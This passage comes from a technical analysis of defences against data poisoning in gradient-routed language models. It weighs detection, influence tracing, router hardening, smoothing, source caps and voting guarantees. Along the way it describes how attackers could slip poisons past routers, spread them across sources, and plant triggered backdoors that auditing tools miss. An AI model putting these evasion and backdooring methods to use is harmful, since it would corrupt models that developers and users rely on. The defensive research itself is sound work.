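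The gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues measured support the check, but only for ordinary test stories and a model trained with perfect labels. Nobody has tested the check on texts chosen to fool a router. Hazardous and ordinary biology would be much harder to separate than Spanish and English, and many harmless biology papers would probably produce large gradients on the parameters reserved for virology.

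An informed attacker would want to compute the ratio for each draft, but the released model no longer contains the removable parameters, and an attacker who plants web pages before pretraining has no model to test. Either attacker could train a small routed model and hope that drafts that pass its check also pass the developer's. Drafts that teach a triggered behaviour but contain no hazardous content would pass easily.

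### Cost and timing

Training normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch, so measuring them separately takes extra work. Privacy researchers have a shortcut called ghost clipping, which computes the size of each example's gradient without storing the gradient itself. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input vector a and an error vector b, and its size is simply |a| × |b|. If these lengths are 5 and 2, the size is 10, however many entries the matrix has. For a text with several tokens, with s and t running over all positions,

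size² = sum over all pairs s, t of (a_s · a_t) × (b_s · b_t)

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) adapted the shortcut to language models. In theory, it cuts the memory needed for GPT-2's large embedding layer by a factor of at least 22, but training is slower. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the method assumes each layer's contribution can be computed separately and then added up. The attention heads and hidden units reserved in SGTM should meet this requirement, since layers don't share them.

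Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) measured the size of each example's gradient without slowing training (*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*). They did this only in normalisation layers, which are not among SGTM's removable parameters.

The larger burden is a second pass through the model. SGTM switches off the removable parameters for text labelled benign, so the developer must process that text again with them on. This would roughly double the computation for every text checked. The developer could reduce it by running the check on a much smaller routed model, provided that its removable parameters respond to the same texts as the larger model's.

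The check is also nearly useless early in training, because there is no reason to expect the removable parameters to respond more strongly to Spanish than to English before they have specialised. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found something similar in ordinary image classifiers. Weights selected by their gradients for one class were mostly in the last layers and largely overlapped with those selected for other classes, so gradients alone didn't reveal separate parameters for each class.

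A later check could identify poison that the model saw at the start of training, but by then the kept parameters might already have learned from it. The developer would have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again without the poison. Screening all the data with a small, fully trained routed model before the main run would avoid the need to retrain.

### Tracing a capability back to its source

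A developer can also start from the finished model. Suppose that after ablation it answers virology questions better than expected. An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to those answers, without retraining the model once per example. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence functions to find toxic training examples and suppress their effect, describes the idea as giving one example slightly more weight and calculating how the output would change:

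influence = −(gradient of test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of training loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which accounts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose we ignore H and the virology test has a gradient of (1, 2). A training document with a gradient of (1, 1) then has an influence of −3, so training on it lowers the test loss. A document with a gradient of (2, −1) has no influence.

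For a routed model, the developer could restrict this calculation to the kept parameters and rank only the documents routed as benign. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so practical methods approximate it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) searched for poisons in summarisation training data, such as positive documents paired with negative summaries. It first trained a model on the suspect data, then averaged each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents. For models of 400 million parameters, computing the influences took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Pretraining involves far more data and usually larger models.

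The method assumes that each poisoned example has an unusually large influence. This is plausible when a few examples teach a rule that contradicts the rest of the data. It is less plausible for knowledge, because an attacker can spread it over thousands of documents that each contribute little.

The developer also has to notice the capability first. Anyone who routes virology can test for it, but a backdoor may stay hidden until someone enters the trigger. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, direct questions revealed something odd in every test of models with an unconditional preference for Reagan, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions worked much worse on models whose preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

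### What to do with 100,000 suspects

Reading all 100,248 flagged documents in the base-rate example at two minutes each would take one person about 84 forty-hour weeks. Deleting them would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far too few to install the simple backdoors tested so far. False alarms therefore matter much less if the developer can do without the flagged documents.

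An attacker could respond by submitting 25,000 poisons so that about 250 still got through. But then about one in five flagged documents would be a poison, and even a brief review would reveal the attack. Teaching a model hazardous knowledge takes far more text than installing a simple backdoor, which makes it harder to keep the number of poisons small.

Instead of deleting the flagged documents, the developer can route them to the hazard bucket, so that ablation removes most of what the model learns from them, including any backdoor. Authorised users would keep the useful knowledge from documents flagged by mistake, but they would also get any backdoor. This approach works less well in designs such as GRAM, where some hazardous batches also update the core.

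The list can also help the developer find the attacker. A random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would contain at least one of the 248 poisons about 92% of the time. A reviewer who recognised it could then search the full dataset for similar wording or other documents from the same source. Counting flags by source may work even without a reviewer. If all 250 poisons came from a supplier of 10,000 documents, the detector would flag about 257 of that supplier's documents, and only about ten of those would be false alarms. To avoid this, the attacker would have to spread the poisons over many suppliers or websites.

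## Making routing and training harder to exploit

Detection takes place after the router has sorted the data. A developer can also strengthen the router so that it routes fewer poisoned examples as benign, or change the training rule so that the examples it misroutes help the attacker less.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the router while training it and teaches it the right answer for each attack. The developer looks for router parameters θ that minimise

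average over examples x of [ maximum over allowed changes x′ to x of loss(θ, x′) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, and minimising over θ is ordinary training on the results of that attack.

In *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for image hashes. For each image, they computed a representative code from similar and dissimilar images, much like the pharos code described earlier. In every batch, they took seven steps to push each image's code away from its representative, then updated the network to pull it back. Before this training, their strongest untargeted attack lowered the search score on one photo collection from 77% to 12%. Afterwards, the score under attack was about 50%, but the score without an attack had fallen to 61%.

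Results for targeted attacks, which are closer to what a poisoner needs, were mixed. On the same collection, a score for how many search results came from the attacker's chosen category, weighted towards the top results, fell from 74% to 39%. On another collection, it fell only from 89% to 77%. This may be partly because Yuan and colleagues trained only against untargeted attacks.

There is less evidence for text. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues developed an attack that changes a passage's words while nearly preserving its embedding. To defend against it, they made 7,000 nonsense passages and fine-tuned a search encoder to reject them. The attack's success rate fell by a relative 7.9% on average, so an attack that had worked half the time would still work about 46% of the time. Search quality did not suffer. The test was preliminary, and it was small because each passage takes about two minutes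 to make, or about 230 hours for all 7,000.

A developer can produce some useful training examples without any search, for instance by surrounding a Spanish story with English text and labelling the result Spanish. An attacker with no access to the router would probably try the same disguise. Training on such examples would make the router wrongly flag more harmless pages that mention a hazardous subject in passing, and the router might remain vulnerable to any kind of attack that the developer left out of the training.

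### Secret and changing hyperplanes

If a router hashes embeddings with random hyperplanes, the developer can keep the hyperplanes secret with almost no effort. In the toy example, a turn that always works against known dividing lines works only about 11% of the time against unknown ones. If the developer drew ten independent sets of lines and required a benign result from all ten, the turn would almost never work.

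Secret hyperplanes help much less if the encoder is public, because the attacker can then aim for the middle of a benign region instead of its edge. Suppose a poison's embedding is 5° from that of an ordinary harmless text. If the developer draws 16 hyperplanes at random, the two texts share a bucket with probability (1 − 5/180)^16, or about 64%, even if the attacker knows none of the hyperplanes. When they don't share a bucket, the poison probably lands in a neighbouring one that is also benign. Property-preserving hashes have the same limitation, since they protect only the distances between embeddings.

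A secret encoder is more valuable. The developer could fine-tune a public encoder on private data, which should defeat most gibberish optimised on the public version if the two encoders differ enough. Fluent pages that mix subjects might still get through. A router is easier to keep secret than Apple's NeuralHash, which ran on users' devices, because it never has to leave the developer's systems. The developer should also avoid using the same classifier to screen users' requests, since that could reveal its outputs.

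Changing the hyperplanes from time to time makes any leaked answers less useful. The developer can reuse the stored embeddings but has to work out again which buckets are hazardous.

### Several unlike routers

A developer could also run several routers and treat a text as benign only if every router classifies it as benign. If three routers each miss 10% of hazardous texts and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. However, this also increases false alarms. If each router wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, together they flag 5.9% (1 − 0.98³).

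The errors will not be independent if the routers resemble one another, and an attacker will look for texts that fool all of them. Routers with different designs can still make the same errors. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues made passages to fool one encoder and tested them on four other search models. The passages were almost always less effective against DPR, which has the same basic design as that encoder, than against two of the other models. A developer would have to measure how often attacks transfer between candidate routers.

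A keyword list, an encoder and a language model that reads the text would probably work well together. To get past all three, an attacker has to drop the technical terms, change the apparent subject and hide the meaning from a capable reader. Each change tends to remove part of what a model could learn from the poisoned text, so the combination also makes the poison less effective.

The main drawback of requiring every router to agree is the extra computation, because the slowest router must process every document that the faster ones clear. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' neural classifier processed only the few documents that the keyword list passed on to it. The developer can limit the harm from false alarms by leaving a text unlabelled when the routers disagree.

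### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training and router ensembles come with no guarantee. Randomised smoothing does, within a limited distance. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and uses the most common result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can move the input without changing that result. If there are two classes, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the more common class has probability p, the safe distance is

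R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 2.33 for p = 0.99, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p alone.

If a smoothed router flags a Spanish story with p = 0.99, it also flags every text whose embedding lies within a distance of 0.58 of the story's, which is an angle of about 34° for embeddings of length 1. That would prevent small changes to the embedding from evading the router, but the tokens Ben-Tov and Sharif added turned the embeddings of short messages by at least roughly 76°.

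The developer also has to estimate p by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which uses one group of samples to find the most common class and a second group to put a lower bound on its probability. If all n samples in the second group fall in that class, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001, 100 unanimous samples show only that p is at least 0.93, and reaching 0.99 takes 688. This is practical if the developer adds the noise to a finished embedding, because the encoder runs only once. If the noise changes the text, the encoder has to run 688 times.

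Noise in the text is what a guarantee about words requires, and normally distributed noise can't be added to words. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead deletes each token with a fixed probability d and gives a guarantee in terms of edit distance, the number of token changes that separate two texts. A simple case shows how this works. If an attacker inserts r tokens into a flagged text, all of them disappear with probability d^r, and the classifier then sees what it would have seen without them. The probability of a hazard result is therefore still at least

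d^r × p

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this stays above one half for up to six inserted tokens. Raising d to 0.99 increases the limit to 67, but the classifier then receives an average of only five tokens from a 500-token passage.

*CluCERT* (2025) smooths a classifier by masking some words and replacing them with words of similar meaning, which protects against scattered word changes. *Text-CRS* (2023) needs a separate scheme for each of four kinds of word-level edit. Both methods are poorly suited to stopping a poisoner, because their guarantees cover only texts within a few edits of one that the router already classifies correctly, and a poisoner can write a new page or add thousands of words. Smoothing also tends to make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, a trade-off that several studies cited in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022)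 describe as inherent.

### Reserving the benign label

The training rule can also protect against the router's mistakes. SGTM's removable parameters can absorb hazardous content that the router missed if the text is unlabelled, but not if it is labelled benign. A developer could therefore reserve the benign label for trusted sources. All other text, including harmless-looking pages from the open web, would stay unlabelled unless the router flagged it as hazardous.

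If the removable parameters absorb misses chosen by an attacker as effectively as random ones, the kept parameters learn only as much from a million missed Spanish tokens as from about 6,700 ordinary ones. The figure for chosen misses is unknown, but it should rarely be worse than with the benign label.

The policy may not hurt SGTM much, because Shilov and colleagues already gave the benign label to only 10% of the non-biology articles in their Wikipedia experiment. But they chose those articles at random, whereas trusted sources might be mostly books and reference works. The kept parameters might then learn to work without the removable ones on formal prose but not on forum posts. A source also needs more than a familiar name to count as trusted, since an attacker can edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken.

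In GRAM, the same policy would run every module on most of the training text. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module is a tenth as wide as the core block beside it, so four modules add about 40% to the computation in those blocks. Roland and colleagues also found that activating random modules too often on general text can interfere with what the core and the modules learn. But general performance fell only slightly when half of the labels were missing.

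The policy does almost nothing against triggered behaviours, which absorption barely affects.

### Limiting each source

A cap on how much text any one source can contribute makes it harder for an attacker to supply enough poison. The number of sources the attacker needs depends on the payload:

| Payload | Amount needed | Example of a cap | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 250 documents | 10 documents per source | 25 |
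| Preference taught in fine-tuning | 2,000 of 5,000 answers | 5% of the dataset per supplier | 8 |
| Substantial knowledge of a subject | 50 million tokens (illustrative) | 100,000 tokens per source | 500 |

For backdoors, the cap on documents from any one source has to be an absolute number. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 250 documents are only 0.00025%, so any plausible percentage cap would let one source supply all 250.

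Caps work best where sources are hard to create. A company that buys fine-tuning data can check who its suppliers are and that eight of them aren't the same person. On the web, an attacker can register or buy many domains, so needing 25 sources is only a small obstacle. A strict cap would also exclude most of the text from large, useful sites. The developer could exempt sites with strong editorial control and, on sites where anyone can post, treat each contributor as a separate source.

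### Routing passages instead of pages

Checking pages in short passages makes padding much less useful, and routing each passage separately means a correct flag doesn't exclude the rest of the page. If a 2,000-token page has 200 tokens of Spanish in one passage, the router can flag that passage and let the other 1,800 tokens of English train the kept parameters.

Routing can also be decided token by token. When Roland and colleagues removed a module, a small number of tokens specific to its subject accounted for most of the increase in loss. This suggests that a model learns little virology from many of the words on a virology page, so the kept parameters could safely be trained on them. However, a single token carries little context, and a sentence made up of common words can still be hazardous.

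Smaller units also complicate training. SGTM masks each parameter's gradient after summing it over all tokens, so hazardous and benign passages from the same page must go through the model separately. The developer could instead split the page into separate training examples, but the model would then get less practice with long documents. Cloud and colleagues' activation masks can vary by token within one pass, but they let more hazardous information reach parameters that remain after ablation.

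An attacker can respond by spreading the lesson more thinly, with a sentence or two in each passage. Overlapping passages make this harder, but if each passage overlaps half of the next one, the router processes nearly every token twice.

### A guarantee from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee against poisoned training data that doesn't require the developer to recognise any of the poison. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of k partitions. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition and takes the class with the most votes as the prediction. Adding one poisoned example changes only one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

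Suppose that 50 models classify an image and 35 vote for "dog" and 15 for "cat". Each poison can at most move one vote from dog to cat, which reduces the lead by two:

poisons withstood = (35 − 15) / 2 = 10

Ten poisons could at worst produce a 25–25 tie. If ties go to "cat", the guarantee covers only nine. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different partition.

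The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses which partition each poison enters, because it already assumes the worst case, in which every poison enters a different partition and changes a vote. Putting all ten in the same partition would change only one vote. In their experiments, Levine and Feizi hashed each image by adding up its pixel values, which an attacker could easily control. However, each example's partition must depend on that example alone, so that adding a poison can't move any other example.

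Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 50 models together reached 70% accuracy and were guaranteed to withstand nine poisons on the median test image. With 250 models, each trained on about 200 photographs, accuracy fell to 56% and the median guarantee to five. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 3,000 models reached 93% accuracy and withstood 509 poisons. Getting one answer also requires running all k models.

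*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees than the original method by training several models on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if its conjecture is true, voting over partitions is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't work without the poisoned training data.

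A single classifier can be very easy to poison. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can change only labels. In one set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier that fits the data to read a particular 0 as a 4. They also proved that finding the smallest number of changes needed is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool instead computes upper and lower bounds on that number.

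### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a routed model

A routed language model also divides its training data into buckets, but the modules trained on those buckets share parameters. If 50 modules share one core, a poison in one bucket that changes the core affects all 50, so it could in principle change every vote. In SGTM, any text labelled benign updates the kept parameters, which every user receives.

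Levine and Feizi share parameters in one version of their method, designed for attackers who can change only labels. All its classifiers use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 partitions, its prediction for the median CIFAR-10 image withstood 392 changed training labels, and its accuracy was 89%. Sharing is safe there because the attacker can't change the images. Someone who poisons a language model writes the training text itself, so features learned from all the text would spread the poison to every classifier.

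Clusters learned from the training data break the guarantee in another way. Suppose four texts have one-number embeddings of 1, 3, 9 and 11, and the developer groups them around two averages, which gives the clusters {1, 3} and {9, 11}. If an attacker adds a text at 30, the best two clusters become {1, 3, 9, 11} and {30}. The one poisoned text has moved two clean texts into another cluster, so both models now train on different data. Random hyperplanes avoid this problem if the developer fixes them in advance and uses an encoder that was never trained on the suspect data.

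How separate networks produce an answer affects how easily a poisoner can exploit them. In Chaubard and colleagues' design, a new text's cluster determines which networks respond to it. A poisoner can therefore concentrate on the cluster that handles the questions they want to affect, without having to win a majority across all the networks.

A developer could meet every condition by training separate language models on fixed partitions of the data and having them vote on each token. But k models cannot guarantee resistance to more than k/2 poisoned documents. To guarantee resistance to the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, the developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on 0.2% of the data, and all 500 would have to choose the same token.

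Voting suits the router better, because a router is small and produces a single label. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, which is enough for 50 routers with nearly 4,000 documents each. Voting among 50 routers would protect against at most 25 poisoned examples in the router's training data. The attacks on learned image hashes described earlier used 65 or 100, so a guarantee against even the smaller number would need at least 130 routers. Voting gives no guarantee against chosen misses, because most of the routers may mislabel a hazardous text that looks benign.

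### Routing and filtering against the same attacker

Filtering and routing can use the same classifier, so the same poisons get past both. What happens next depends on how the classifier treats the poison:

| Classifier's verdict | With filtering | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | No model trains on it | Mainly the removable parameters learn it, and the full version keeps it |
| Uncertain | The whole model learns it, unless the developer also deletes uncertain text | The removable parameters may absorb most of it |
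| Benign | The whole model learns it | The kept parameters learn it |

Routing therefore has no advantage over filtering for poison that the classifier confidently labels benign. For unlabelled poison, the advantage depends on how well the removable parameters absorb examples that an attacker chose to slip past the classifier. If they absorb nothing, routing does about as well as filtering.

Filtering is safer than routing for poisons that the classifier catches, because it keeps them out of every version of the model. Routing leaves any backdoor they create in the version for authorised users. Under routing, correctly flagged text can also leave traces in the parameters that are kept when the others are removed.

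A filter can also delete uncertain text, at the cost of useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured this cost on Wikipedia as the share of computation that an ordinary model could save and still match the performance of the filtered or routed one. A negative figure means that the method improved performance:

| Method | Cost on medicine, chemistry and environment | Cost on general topics |
|---|---|---|
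| Filtering out biology | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and those related subjects | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% |

All three methods removed nearly all the biology, with SGTM slightly ahead. The filtered models improved on general topics because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. Filtering out only biology is therefore the least damaging choice for a developer who needs just one public model and trusts the classifier. SGTM becomes more attractive when the classifier misses a lot, because the alternative is to delete whole neighbouring subjects. In the Spanish experiments, SGTM's disadvantage in English also shrank as the classifier got worse.

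Shilov and colleagues also argue that routing works better in larger models, because leakage fell with model size. But that trend comes from small models in which randomly missed documents were left unlabelled, so it is weak evidence about poisons with a benign label and no evidence about backdoors. The number of poisons needed for a simple backdoor stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter has to catch a larger share of the attacker's documents if the attacker can submit more of them.

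A developer can also combine the two methods by deleting material that no authorised user needs and routing the rest. This keeps the most dangerous flagged text, and any backdoor in it, out of the full version as well.
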